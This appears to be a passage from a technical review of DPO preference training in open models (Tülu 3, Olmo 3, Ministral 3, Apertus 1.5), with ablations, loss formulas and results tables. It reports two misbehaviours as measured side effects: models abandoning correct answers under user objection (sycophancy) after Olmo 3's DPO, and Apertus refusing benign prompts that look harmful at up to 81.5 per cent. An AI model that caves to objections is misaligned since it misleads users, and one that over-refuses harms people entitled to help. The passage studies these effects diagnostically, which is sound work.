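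For some prompts, one of the two answers came from the supervised version of Tülu 3 and the other from a different model. The project called these pairs on-policy, in the looser sense of the term. They make up 19,444 of the 271,409 pairs for the 8B model, or about 7 per cent.

Lambert and colleagues compared three sets of answer pairs on the same prompts: pairs written entirely by other models, pairs in which one answer was always the 8B model's own, and a combination of the two. Including the model's own answers improved the average score, though the comparison does not show that 7 per cent is the right share. The improvement agrees with Tang and colleagues, who found that at least one answer in a pair should come from the starting model.

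**New and repeated prompts.** DPO worked slightly better with 100,000 prompts that the model had not seen in supervised fine-tuning than with 100,000 that it had. But when the team added unseen prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, to a mix that already contained seen ones, the average score fell from 62.27 to 61.55. The final 8B mix left out the unseen WildChat prompts, while the 70B mix included 82,783 of them. The results therefore only weakly favour unseen prompts. Adding more distinct prompts clearly helped, but expanding UltraFeedback from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs by forming more pairs from the same prompts left the average about the same.

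**The loss.** The team tried several losses on UltraFeedback, starting from an early supervised checkpoint. Length-normalised DPO divides each answer's log-ratio by its number of tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{T_c}\,\ell_\theta(y_c)-\frac{\beta}{T_r}\,\ell_\theta(y_r)\right)$$

The division means that $\beta$ has to be much larger. For two 300-token answers, a value of 5 has the same effect as 0.017 in ordinary DPO. The table shows the better of two runs for SimPO and PPO, the only run for DPO, and three of the six runs for the length-normalised version:

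| Loss | $\beta$ | Learning rate | Passes | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | – | – | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 10 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 1 | 52.9 |
| DPO | 0.1 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 3 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 0.05 | $10^{-6}$ | 1 | 55.5 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 3 | 53.4 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 | $10^{-7}$ | 3 | 56.1 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 1 | 57.3 |

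Lambert and colleagues concluded that length-normalised DPO works best, but they tried ordinary DPO only once, with three passes over the data. Going from three passes to one raised the length-normalised score by 3.9 points, more than the gap between the two losses. Ordinary DPO might have gained as much from stopping earlier. The table is therefore stronger evidence against repeated passes over a fixed dataset than for length normalisation.

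A later comparison of DPO with PPO used the same prompts for both. PPO scored slightly lower and took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took 4 hours on one. Because the team had trained the reward model only once and had not tuned it, they based their choice of DPO more on its lower compute use than on its higher score.

The best learning rate for the 70B model depended on the preference data. Lowering the rate from $5\times10^{-7}$ to $2\times10^{-7}$ reduced the average score from 72.74 to 71.17 with one data mix, but raised it from 71.14 to 74.35 with the final mix. Three supervised 70B runs that differed only in their random seed scored between 70.0 and 72.6, so a single comparison with a gap of 1 or 2 points is weak evidence at this size. The 8B model varied less, scoring between 59.8 and 60.1 across five seeds.

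After DPO came reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a verifier supplies the reward. The table gives averages over one benchmark for each of five skills. The team used the development benchmarks to make its choices and did not look at scores on the unseen ones until the end:

| Model and benchmarks | Supervised | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, development | 64.9 | 68.3 | 68.8 |
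| 8B, unseen | 29.9 | 31.9 | 32.4 |
| 70B, development | 78.1 | 80.5 | 80.7 |
| 70B, unseen | 41.0 | 44.4 | 44.4 |

DPO produced most of the gain, and much of it carried over to the unseen benchmarks. In the 405B version, however, DPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 30.4 to 49.8 per cent but lowered the MATH score from 63.4 to 59.9. RLVR then raised the MATH score to 67.3. According to Ai2's release announcement, *Tülu 3* (2024), RLVR produced larger gains when it started from the supervised model, but the best final models went through DPO first.

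Lambert and colleagues also tried online DPO on mathematics, using labels from a reward model and starting from a Tülu 3 model already trained with offline DPO. It brought little or no improvement on school mathematics and lowered the MATH score. Lanchantin and colleagues had much better results with online DPO on mathematics, but their labels came from a verifier. Lambert and colleagues did not pursue the method far enough to find out whether this explains the difference.

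### Olmo 3

Ai2 later trained Olmo 3 from scratch and released it with all of its data in November 2025. Its two main versions are Olmo 3 Think, which writes a long reasoning trace before each answer, and Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly.

Supervised training had stopped helping Olmo 3 Think. It had already been trained on about 2.3 million examples, mostly traces by the strong open models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that further supervised training on traces from Qwen3 32B lowered the 7B model's average over ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5, with a decline on every one.

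The developers suspect that the new traces were worse than those the model had already been trained on. But Qwen3 32B itself averages 83.2 on these benchmarks, far above the 7B model, so poor quality is not an obvious explanation. Training the model to imitate a different model may also have disrupted behaviour that already worked. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

The same traces became useful as the chosen responses in preference pairs. The rejected responses were generated by Qwen3 0.6B, whose average score is only 35.1. This follows the delta learning hypothesis of Geng and colleagues, that the gap between the two responses matters more than the quality of either. DPO on these pairs raised the average score from 70.3 to 72.9. The gains were largest on hard mathematics and programming, while IFEval fell from 79.7 to 75.2.

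This is a clean ablation of the loss, since both runs used the same chosen answers. It is less clear whether the rejected answers had to be weak, because no run replaced them with, for example, the policy's own wrong answers. The two-model design was partly a necessity, because Tülu 3's method needs a varied pool of models and few open models wrote out their reasoning.

The developers removed chosen answers in which the model claimed to be another company's product, but did not filter the rejected answers because faulty ones might add useful contrast. They found that stopping early was important, so they trained for at most one pass over the data and tuned the size of the dataset.

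They also tested whether this stage was worth keeping before reinforcement learning. Both the supervised model and the DPO model went through 1,000 steps of RLVR:

| Starting model | Average before RLVR | Average after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 70.1 | 71.9 |
| Supervised, then DPO | 72.7 | 74.1 |

The DPO model kept most of its head start after RLVR, though the final gap depended on the benchmark. The two models ended level on a mathematics test that RLVR trained for directly, but the DPO model kept its lead on AlpacaEval, where RLVR barely improved scores. The developers say the supervised model never came out ahead, but in their table it leads by 0.2 and 0.5 points on two of the ten benchmarks. With only one run per model, differences this small are not meaningful.

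The DPO model solved more competition problems when it had up to 32 attempts at each, so DPO had done more than make it surer of answers it already gave. That makes it a better starting point for RLVR, which learns from correct answers among the samples, even though DPO lowered the model's entropy and might have reduced the variety of those samples. A longer run might still close the gap, since the 32B version was still improving after 2,300 steps, when the developers ran out of compute.

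Olmo 3 Instruct used a larger DPO mix of 125,000 pairs from the two Qwen3 models, 125,000 pairs drawn from a pool of 23 models and judged by GPT-4.1, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations. The developers found that the two kinds of pairs complemented each other. DPO raised the 7B Instruct model's average on the same ten benchmarks from 41.1 to 48.6, a much larger gain than for Think, which had started far higher. Its AlpacaEval win rate rose from 21.8 to 43.3 per cent.

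### The same kind of pairs in other models

Hugging Face used a similar arrangement for its small open model SmolLM3, pairing traces from a stronger reasoning model with traces from a weaker one. SmolLM3 is the only earlier reasoning model that the Olmo 3 developers cite as including preference training.

Instella-MoE was trained on Olmo 3's preference pairs, reused directly. It is a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which a router sends each token through a few of many parallel subnetworks, called experts. About 3 billion of its 16 billion parameters are active for any one token. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) states that standard DPO on these pairs converged normally but made the model less accurate. The same recipe did not reduce accuracy in a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token.

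The developers traced the problem to load balancing, which adjusts the router so that all experts get a similar amount of work. They had set its strength for earlier stages with much higher learning rates. During DPO the learning rate was only $8\times10^{-8}$, and load balancing kept changing the router. In two otherwise identical runs, the router's top-ranked expert differed from the supervised model's for 54 per cent of tokens with load balancing on and 5 per cent with it off. The developers switched it off for the final run and report better answers with reasoning intact.

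When a mixture-of-experts model loses accuracy during DPO, a quick first check is to compare which experts the router selects before and after a short run. A developer who saw only the falling accuracy here might have blamed old answers or a bad dataset.

### Problems that the benchmarks did not explain

Some of the most useful complaints are in *Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026), the slides from a July talk about bringing the delta learning idea into Olmo 3. The complaints are brief notes without measurements, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

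One problem was that the model introduced itself as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. This comes from training on other models' answers, and is presumably why the developers filtered the chosen answers. The model may also pick up other models' habits, which are harder to filter out because an answer can show them without naming the model that wrote it.

In another case, a model scored better on hallucination tests, but the team had the impression that it hallucinated more in conversation. Geng and Lambert attribute this to length bias. Longer answers contain more claims, so a user may see more false ones even if the model does better on short test questions.

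They also could not explain the effect of mixing prompts from different sources. Tülu 3 reports a similar difficulty, with measurements. Its team created preference pairs specifically for instruction following, mathematics and programming, but only the instruction-following pairs improved the benchmark they targeted. The mathematics and programming pairs slightly lowered the overall average.

Perhaps the most important finding is that one supervised checkpoint scored lower than another but led to a far better model after DPO. A team that keeps only its best-scoring supervised checkpoint could therefore discard the better starting point. Running a short DPO pilot from two or three checkpoints would guard against this. In a large organisation, the separate groups improving the supervised data and the preference data at the same time would also need to coordinate.

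In the judge-rated part of the pipeline, the fix was to ensure that the pool included weak models and to use the worst answer as the rejected one, whereas Tülu 3 had used a random lower-rated answer. The final Instruct mix combined the judge-rated pairs with those from the two Qwen3 models.

### Sycophantic agreement after DPO

The two-model pairs had a side effect that Olmo 3's own benchmarks did not cover. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (August 2026), Blank, Ying and colleagues measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the experiments could answer. The user then objected in one of 11 ways, such as asking whether the model was sure or insisting that it was wrong.

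The supervised Olmo 3 7B Instruct model gave in 12.5 per cent of the time. After DPO, it gave in 31.6 per cent of the time, and RLVR left the rate at 33.0. To find out which data was responsible, Blank and colleagues trained on each part separately, then repeated the test with Tülu 3 8B:

| Starting model | Preference data | Rate of giving in |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | None | 12.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Full mix | 31.6% |
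| Olmo 3 7B | Judged pairs only | 21.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Two-model pairs only | 38.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Two-model pairs, labels reversed | 0.6% |
| Tülu 3 8B | None | 11.4% |
| Tülu 3 8B | Its original judged pairs | 7.0% |
| Tülu 3 8B | Same prompts, answers from the two Qwen3 models | 27.0% |

(The main text of the paper gives 35 per cent for the two-model pairs.)

The Tülu 3 rows are especially convincing because the starting model and prompts stayed the same. The reversed labels are weaker evidence because training on them also damaged the model, whose accuracy on the full question set fell from 56 to 39 per cent.

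The pairs themselves do not appear to favour agreeing with the user. Only 4 per cent of the dataset has more than one turn, and a search found 11 examples in which a user corrected a fact. None of the chosen answers in those examples gave in to a false correction. A judge also found that chosen answers agreed with the user's opinion slightly less often than rejected ones.

The cause is a difference between the two writers. Qwen3 32B gave in 13.6 per cent of the time and Qwen3 0.6B only 0.6 per cent. When model $C$ writes every chosen answer and model $R$ every rejected one, the labels record only which model wrote what. Given two answers, the probability that the first is the chosen one is

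$$\sigma\left(\log\frac{p_C(y_1\mid x)}{p_R(y_1\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_C(y_2\mid x)}{p_R(y_2\mid x)}\right)$$

where $p_C$ and $p_R$ are the two models' probabilities for an answer. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the reward $\log(p_C/p_R)$. Putting that reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_C(y\mid x)}{p_R(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

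Training therefore favours whatever $C$ does more often than $R$, including habits that nobody meant to reward. The formula applies only to the prompts in the data, so how training affects the model's behaviour in arguments with a user depends on how the model generalises.

Blank and colleagues tested the idea with 15 pairs of models from three families. In each pair, one model wrote the chosen answers and the other wrote the rejected ones. The logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates of giving in accounted for about three quarters of the variation among the trained models. The model that wrote the chosen answers mattered less by itself. When OLMo 2 32B's answers were preferred to OLMo 2 7B's, the trained model gave in 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 27.1 per cent for the 32B model and 46.4 per cent for the 7B model.

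Contrasting chosen with rejected answers in the loss also contributed to the increase. Supervised training on the chosen answers alone raised the rate to 21.3 per cent, while six other preference losses raised it to between 32.4 and 44.5 per cent.

Filtering out the 60,000 pairs that an interpretability method linked most closely to the behaviour had little effect. Training on smaller random samples of the two-model pairs did less harm, with a rate of 14.3 per cent after 10,000 pairs and 27.3 per cent after 50,000. However, the model also learned less of the intended preference from these samples.

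The size of the increase depends on how the user objects. When the user named a specific wrong answer, the supervised model already gave in 97.5 per cent of the time, and DPO left this almost unchanged at 96.7 per cent. Over all 17 kinds of objection, including six that named a wrong answer, the rate rose from 42.5 to 54.6 per cent. So "more than doubled" is accurate for objections that offer no alternative, and DPO worsened a weakness the supervised model already had. The experiments cover only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and one kind of conversation.

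Before generating a large set of two-model pairs, a developer can ask both models the same questions and compare how often each gives in. If the model that writes the chosen answers gives in much more often, a different pair or a judged pool is safer. Switching from the original Qwen3 pair to the OLMo 2 pair lowered factual accuracy only slightly, from 57.7 to 57.6 per cent. Whether the switch would also preserve the gains in reasoning is unknown.

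### How the recipes compare

| Model | Source of the answers | Rounds | Stabilising measures | Gain from DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | Meta's latest models, labelled by people | 6 | Masked formatting tokens, likelihood term, averaged weights | No separate figure |
| Tülu 3 8B | A pool of models, with some own answers, labelled by GPT-4o | 1 | Length normalisation, one pass | 3.4 points on 5 benchmarks |
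| Olmo 3 Think 7B | Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B | 1 | Early stopping, filtered chosen answers | 2.6 points on 10 benchmarks |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | The same two models, plus a judged pool | 1 | Early stopping | 7.6 points on the same 10 |
| Instella-MoE | Olmo 3 Think's pairs | 1 | Load balancing off, three quarters of a pass | Better answers, by the developers' account |

The gains are not comparable across rows, because the starting models and benchmarks differ.

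Only Meta trained in rounds, and it had people label new answers each time. Its six rounds do not isolate the effect of fresher answers, because every round also added new human judgements, harder prompts and better supervised data. Ai2 trained its models with one round of DPO, mostly on other models' answers, and then with reinforcement learning on their own answers. DPO therefore did not have to correct all of the policy's current mistakes, which may be why such off-policy data was good enough.

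The evidence for these choices is also uneven. Ablations support including some of the model's own answers, contrasting strong traces with weak ones, and running DPO before RLVR, but each result comes from one project. The link between two-model pairs and sycophantic agreement is better supported, because it held for two starting models and many pairs of writers. Only the developers' statements support masking formatting tokens, restricting DPO to the latest batches, and choosing a supervised checkpoint by its results after DPO. All three can be tested in a pilot run, and a team that already keeps several checkpoints would gain most from the last.

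## Reports from open-weight models that generate answers during training

Some developers have moved preference training much closer to the current policy by using online DPO. The policy samples answers to a batch of prompts, a judge labels them, and the DPO loss updates the policy before it samples again. Mistral AI used this method in *Voxtral* (2025) for two models that answer questions about recordings. The policy sampled two answers at a temperature of 0.5, and a text-only reward model judged them from a transcript of the audio. Offline DPO improved the answers, but online DPO improved them more. The developers reused the sampling and scoring software from an earlier reinforcement learning project, which presumably made the switch to online training easier.

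### Ministral 3

Mistral refined the method for three small models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the chat versions went through supervised fine-tuning and then online DPO. For each prompt, the policy sampled two answers at a temperature of 0.7. A pairwise reward model took the conversation and both answers as input and estimated the probability that each answer was better.

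Two samples from the same policy are often about equally good. Ordinary DPO turns even a 51 per cent preference into a definite win, so a near-tie gets the same initial weight as a clear difference. Mistral instead used the probability itself as a *soft label*, in a two-sided loss that weights each answer by its chance of being the better one. The developers describe this loss only in words, but the natural way to write it is

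$$\mathcal{L}=-\,p\,\log\sigma(m)-(1-p)\,\log\sigma(-m),\qquad m=\beta\big[\ell_\theta(y_1)-\ell_\theta(y_2)\big]$$

where $p$ is the judge's probability that $y_1$ is better. The formula matches DP3O, the offline method of Zhang and colleagues, with its $\alpha$ set to zero.

As in DP3O, the push on the margin $m$ is proportional to $p-\sigma(m)$, and a negative push narrows it. For a win probability of 0.7, the soft label compares with DPO's usual hard label ($p=1$) as follows:

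| Margin $m$ | Loss, hard label | Push, hard label | Loss, soft label | Push, soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.20 |
| 0.85 | 0.357 | 0.30 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.12 | 0.727 | $-0.18$ |

With the soft label, the gradient starts less than half as large as with a hard label and reaches zero at a margin of 0.85. With $\beta=0.1$, this margin is a difference of 8.5 between the two log-ratios.

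Soft labels also let $\beta$ determine how far the policy moves, as intended. It loses this role when hard labels leave DPO without a finite solution. If the judge's probabilities follow the Bradley-Terry model, the two-sided loss reaches its minimum when $\beta$ times the gap in log-ratios equals the gap in reward, which is the solution from which DPO was derived.

This works only if the probabilities are accurate. If the judge reported 90 per cent confidence on pairs where it was right 70 per cent of the time, the target margin would be 2.20 instead of 0.85. Mistral calibrated the probabilities by adjusting the judge's temperature, which normally means dividing the log-odds by a constant. In this example, a constant of 2.6 would correct the error.

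Mistral also rescaled the loss to make training less sensitive to the choice of $\beta$, but gave no formula. One simple way would be to divide the loss by $\beta$. Without this, lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 would make the gradient at the start of training ten times smaller, because that gradient is proportional to $\beta$. The target gap in log-ratios would still depend on $\beta$.

### Endless answers and the evidence for online training

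A model sometimes repeats a passage without ever ending its answer. During Ministral 3's training, any sampled answer with such a loop automatically lost the comparison. The developers consider online training particularly important for removing this fault, which a fixed dataset from other models would rarely contain. The policy could also run tools while generating answers, which improved its tool use.

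*Ministral 3* reports that online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than either supervised training or offline DPO, but gives no figures for this comparison. Its published benchmarks compare finished models, such as the 14B chat model, which scored 55.1 on Arena-Hard, and Qwen3 14B without its thinking mode, which scored 42.7. Those two models differ in much more than their preference training.

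*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) provides some independent support for generating answers during training. It found that online methods did significantly better when the reward model that had labelled the dataset could also label new answers. It recommends training online if a strong reward model or verifier exists, and building a new offline dataset for each round if people do the labelling.

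A model can also gain some of the benefit of preference training by learning from another model that has had it. During supervised fine-tuning, the Ministral 3 models learned to reproduce the next-token probabilities of a larger Mistral model, the teacher. A preference-trained teacher was always substantially better than one trained only with supervised fine-tuning. The advantage remained after the smaller model's own preference training.

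### Online DPO after reinforcement learning

The reasoning versions of Ministral 3 went through supervised training on reasoning traces, then GRPO, then online DPO. Reasoning models often do worse in ordinary conversation, and the last stage was meant to correct this. The developers removed the reasoning trace before the reward model scored an answer, so the score depended only on what a user would read.

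Online DPO substantially improved the 8B and 14B models on all the chat benchmarks tested. The 3B model did not improve significantly on public benchmarks, but people preferred it in Mistral's internal evaluation, so Mistral released that version. The 3B model was also more sensitive to training settings, so its benchmark results are not enough to judge whether online DPO suits small models in general.

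### Phoenix-VL 1.5

Singapore's Home Team Science and Technology Agency worked with Mistral to apply the same method to a much larger model, with 123 billion parameters. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (May 2026) describes the model, which adapts Mistral Medium 3.1 to Singapore's languages, laws and institutions. Its preference stage used a 5-billion-token dataset that included answers people had already ranked.

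For newly generated pairs, a pairwise reward model supplied the soft label. At a win probability of 55 per cent, the initial gradient is a tenth as large as with a hard label. The stage was not fully on-policy, because it also used stored answers ranked by humans. For these, the developers used *conservative DPO*, which is the two-sided loss with the same probability for every pair, $p=1-\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the margin stops growing at 2.20. The fixed probability protects against occasional labelling mistakes but does not distinguish close comparisons from obvious ones.

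The developers stopped training early because their evaluation scores had levelled off. That was sensible, since other preference runs often peaked well before the end of their data, but the report does not give the scores over time or the number of updates. After training, 3.8 per cent of answers still ran on without end. The developers describe this as a reduction but give no earlier rate.

The model's score on Collie, a test of following precise writing constraints, rose from 0.422 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.475 after online DPO. The model's report attributes this gain to online DPO, but the model also trained on about 22 billion tokens of Singapore-related data between the two measurements, so online DPO may not account for all of it.

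### Apertus 1.5

Apertus is a fully open project led by the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre. Its October 2026 report, *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, has much more detail on the preference stage than Mistral's. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) trained an 8B and a 70B model with supervised fine-tuning, then RLVR, then DPO. They used only online DPO for the 8B model, and offline DPO followed by online DPO for the 70B model.

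Both methods used the prompts from Olmo 3's preference dataset but discarded its answers. For the offline pairs, 24 models with 0.5 to 675 billion parameters answered each prompt. Qwen3 235B rated the answers from 1 to 5, and each pair consisted of the highest-rated answer and the lowest-rated one.

The resulting 245,898 pairs were less varied than one would expect from a pool of 24 models. Qwen models wrote 76 per cent of the chosen answers, and three small models from other families wrote 73 per cent of the rejected ones. The judge was a Qwen model that also wrote 22 per cent of the chosen answers, so the developers could not rule out that it favoured its own answers. Almost all the rejected answers had ratings close to the minimum. The earlier evidence on shortcuts and on rejected answers that are too easy is therefore relevant to this dataset too.

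In online DPO, the policy sampled 12 answers per prompt at 8B and 8 at 70B, with a temperature of 1. The judge chose the best and the worst, and the policy made one update on each batch. The loss used hard labels, but picking the extremes of 8 or 12 answers avoids many of the near-ties for which Mistral used soft ones. The main settings were:

| Setting | Offline DPO, 70B | Online DPO, 8B | Online DPO, 70B |
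|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta$ | 25, length-normalised | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Learning rate | $10^{-6}$ | $5\times10^{-6}$ | $2.5\times10^{-6}$ |
| Pairs per update | 128 | 256 | 512 |
| Updates | 1,921 | 948 | 474 |
| Machines for training | 16 | 16 | 128 |
| Machines for judging | – | 8 | 16 |

Each online run took less than 12 hours. At four GPUs per machine, each used at most about 1,150 GPU hours for the 8B model and 6,900 for the 70B model.

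A smaller judge helped make this practical. Online training used Qwen3.6 27B to rate only helpfulness, instead of using the 235B model to rate four qualities and averaging the ratings. The smaller model was at least as accurate as the larger one on three tests of judging ability. The four ratings were strongly correlated, so dropping three of them lost little information.

### Gains and side effects at each stage

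The 8B model had a further stage, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), to align it with the project's published charter of values. The policy wrote an answer, and a judge commented on how it could follow the charter better. The starting model then computed next-token probabilities for the same answer with this feedback in view, and the policy learned to match them without seeing the feedback. The table follows both models through all their stages:

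| Model and stage | Average, 37 development benchmarks | Average, 6 held-out benchmarks | AlpacaEval | IFEval | MATH | Tokens per answer | Degenerate answers | Refusals of seemingly harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, supervised | 47.3 | 48.2 | 20.0 | 80.2 | 35.2 | 347 | 2.9% | 3.6% |
| 8B, RLVR | 49.3 | 50.2 | 20.6 | 85.8 | 39.7 | 359 | 1.7% | 7.6% |
| 8B, DPO | 54.8 | 52.6 | 32.7 | 89.6 | 44.6 | 338 | 0.6% | 79.0% |
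| 8B, SDPO | 55.0 | 51.7 | 42.7 | 90.0 | 41.4 | 347 | 1.1% | 81.5% |
| 70B, supervised | 52.2 | 53.2 | 22.6 | 83.5 | 38.0 | 367 | 11.2% | 2.9% |
| 70B, RLVR | 55.3 | 55.7 | 25.9 | 90.8 | 45.8 | 253 | 10.6% | 24.7% |
| 70B, DPO | 61.2 | 56.4 | 59.4 | 89.8 | 52.8 | 495 | 3.3% | 67.6% |

Preference training raised the development average by 5.5 points at 8B and 5.9 at 70B, but the held-out averages, which the developers did not use to make choices, rose by only 2.4 and 0.7 points. CommonsenseQA alone accounts for 1.3 of the 5.5 points at 8B. RLVR had lowered that score from 50.8 to 27.6, and DPO raised it to 75.5. An intermediate supervised checkpoint had already reached 74.5, so DPO probably restored an ability the model had before.

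The increase in refusals is a serious side effect. The prompts in the last column are meant to look harmful but be benign. Some deserve a refusal, so the developers consider only the trend meaningful, but a rise from 7.6 to 79.0 per cent is very large. The developers do not identify a cause. About 11 per cent of the training prompts came from safety datasets, and a judge that rewards refusing harmful requests could have taught the model to refuse too broadly. In the earlier experiments on displacement, DPO made models refuse *less* often, so a developer needs to test for changes in both directions.

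For the 8B model, the developers compared online and offline DPO from the same supervised checkpoint. Online DPO with eight samples per prompt raised the score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows checkable instructions, from 80.2 to 86.1, while offline DPO left it at 80.0. Online DPO did almost as well as RLVR on this test, even though its judge did not run the checks. On Multi-IF, a multilingual, multi-turn version of the test, online DPO gained 7.4 points and offline DPO 3.2.

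Freshness may not explain most of this advantage, because the answers, judge and loss also differed. In the "online" runs that the developers used to choose the learning rate, a software error caused the starting model to write all the answers throughout training. The best of these runs gained 4.4 points over the supervised model, compared with 3.7 for offline DPO on other models' answers. In a later comparison, presumably after the fix, online training gained 3.2 points and offline DPO gained 2.6. The lead over offline DPO was about the same with old answers as with new ones. The two comparisons used different checkpoints and benchmarks, so they are only weak evidence that using the model's own answers mattered more than how recent they were.

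In the later comparison, an equal mixture of online and offline pairs gained 4.1 points, and offline followed by online DPO gained 4.0. When the developers repeated the test on four final checkpoints, online DPO matched the mixture, so they chose online DPO because it was simpler.

### Short answers at 70B

Online DPO alone was less successful at 70B. The developers first tried it on the supervised version of their previous model, Apertus 1.0 70B:

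| Learning rate and $\beta$ | Overall average | Coding | Mathematics | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.3 | 60.5 | 27.2 | 280 |
| $5\times10^{-6}$ and 0.1, as for the 8B model | 47.6 | 44.3 | 20.7 | 160 |
| $2\times10^{-6}$ and 0.35 | 48.9 | 61.0 | 29.3 | 253 |
| $2\times10^{-6}$ and 0.25 | 49.1 | 60.0 | 28.7 | 246 |

With the 8B settings, answers became much shorter and the coding and mathematics scores fell sharply. A lower learning rate with a larger $\beta$ avoided most of this, so the failure was at least partly due to tuning.

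The new 70B model had another problem. RLVR had already shortened its answers from 367 to 253 tokens before preference training began. From that checkpoint, the results were:

| Preference training | Overall average | Chat | Tokens per answer | Degenerate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 19.5 | 253 | 10.6% |
| Online | 55.5 | 24.2 | 231 | 2.2% |
| Mixture | 55.6 | 24.4 | 242 | 1.1% |
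| Offline | 56.1 | 39.5 | 501 | 10.6% |

Offline DPO made answers long again and doubled the chat score, but did not reduce degenerate answers. Online DPO had the opposite effect. Running offline DPO first and then online DPO gave both benefits. The released model's answers average 495 tokens, and degenerate answers fell to 3.3 per cent. Together, the two stages raised the development average by 5.9 points, compared with 2.1 for offline DPO alone in this table. The benchmark versions and judges differ, but most of the gain seems to have come from the online stage.

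The online run in this table reused the 8B model's learning rate and $\beta$. Xu and colleagues do not report running online DPO alone from the RLVR checkpoint with the gentler settings that had worked on Apertus 1.0. The results therefore support their two-stage recipe without showing that a 70B model always needs it.

### Larger models and older answers

Noukhovitch et al. and Tang et al. found that larger policies lose less performance when they train on old answers. If that trend continued, offline and online DPO should give increasingly similar results as models grow. In Apertus 1.5, however, the online version had the higher average at 8B, and the offline version had the higher average at 70B.

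The two sets of results are compatible because Noukhovitch and colleagues varied only the age of the policy's own answers, while the Apertus comparison mainly varied the source of the answers. A large model may train well on its own old answers and still benefit from answers it would never generate itself.

At 70B, the policy wrote short answers after RLVR, so the judge seems to have had few long ones to choose from, however fresh the samples were. The offline pairs came from other models and probably supplied the missing long answers. The 8B model's answers had not become shorter during RLVR, and online DPO alone was enough for it. Zephyr showed the same pattern in experiments by Sun and colleagues. The starting policy's typical outputs may therefore matter more here than its size.

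The experiments also differed in ways that affect how far a policy drifts. The short summaries of Noukhovitch and colleagues left little room for a change in length, whereas the Apertus runs allowed 2,048 tokens. The learning rate for the 8B model was also about five times what Lanchantin and colleagues used for their online runs. The judge's instructions for rating helpfulness favour concise answers, which could push a model that already writes briefly towards even shorter answers.

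Before running online DPO on a model trained with reinforcement learning, a developer can sample about a dozen answers to each of several hundred prompts and compare their lengths with those of answers the judge rates highly. If even the longest samples are much too short, offline DPO on other models' answers is a sensible first step. Otherwise, a lower learning rate is worth trying before an extra stage.

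### Preference stages in 2026 recipes

The order of preference training and reinforcement learning has also changed. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 used DPO first, partly to give reinforcement learning a better starting point. Apertus 1.5 and the reasoning versions of Ministral 3 used DPO after reinforcement learning, where it mainly improves conversation. None of these projects compared the two orders on the same model.

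Many recent recipes have no separate DPO stage at all. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, outline how the standard sequence of supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLVR from 2024 gave way to large-scale reinforcement learning in 2025, and then to recipes that train several specialist models and combine them. They list these stages for models released in the first half of 2026:

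| Model | Stages after pretraining |
|---|---|
| MiMo Flash V2 | Supervised training, about six specialists, distillation into one model |
| DeepSeek V4 | More than ten specialists, distillation into one model |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Supervised training, two rounds of distillation from more than ten specialists |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | Reinforcement learning of three specialists, supervised training on their traces, more reinforcement learning |
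| Kimi K2.5 | Supervised training, reinforcement learning on text and images together |
| GLM-5 | Supervised training, then reinforcement learning for reasoning, for acting as an agent and for general use |

The first three use *multi-teacher on-policy distillation*. Developers first train a specialist for each area, such as mathematics or programming. The final model then writes its own answers, and at every token it learns to match the next-token probabilities of the relevant specialist, $\pi_T$:

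$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

If the model gives two possible next tokens probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent and the specialist gives them 90 and 10, that step adds 0.31 to the loss. This loss gives the model a target at every step, whereas a preference label covers a whole answer. The model also trains on its own current answers. However, the method needs a specialist that already does better than the model, and someone has to train that specialist by another method.

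Lambert and Timbers attribute the rise of this approach to practical problems with training mathematics, programming and agent tasks in a single reinforcement learning run. Such a run is expensive, and improving performance in one area eventually reduces it in another. Separate specialist models are easier to train, and different teams can work on them at the same time.

Developers may still be using preferences even though these outlines don't mention DPO. The survey describes each recipe in only a few words, and MiMo Flash V2's specialists went through older kinds of post-training, which may have included preference training. Preferences can also enter through reinforcement learning. For the reasoning versions of *Ministral 3*, a language model judged answers to general prompts against a list of criteria, and the share of criteria met was the reward for GRPO. These models then went through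 online DPO, which substantially improved the 8B and 14B versions on chat benchmarks.
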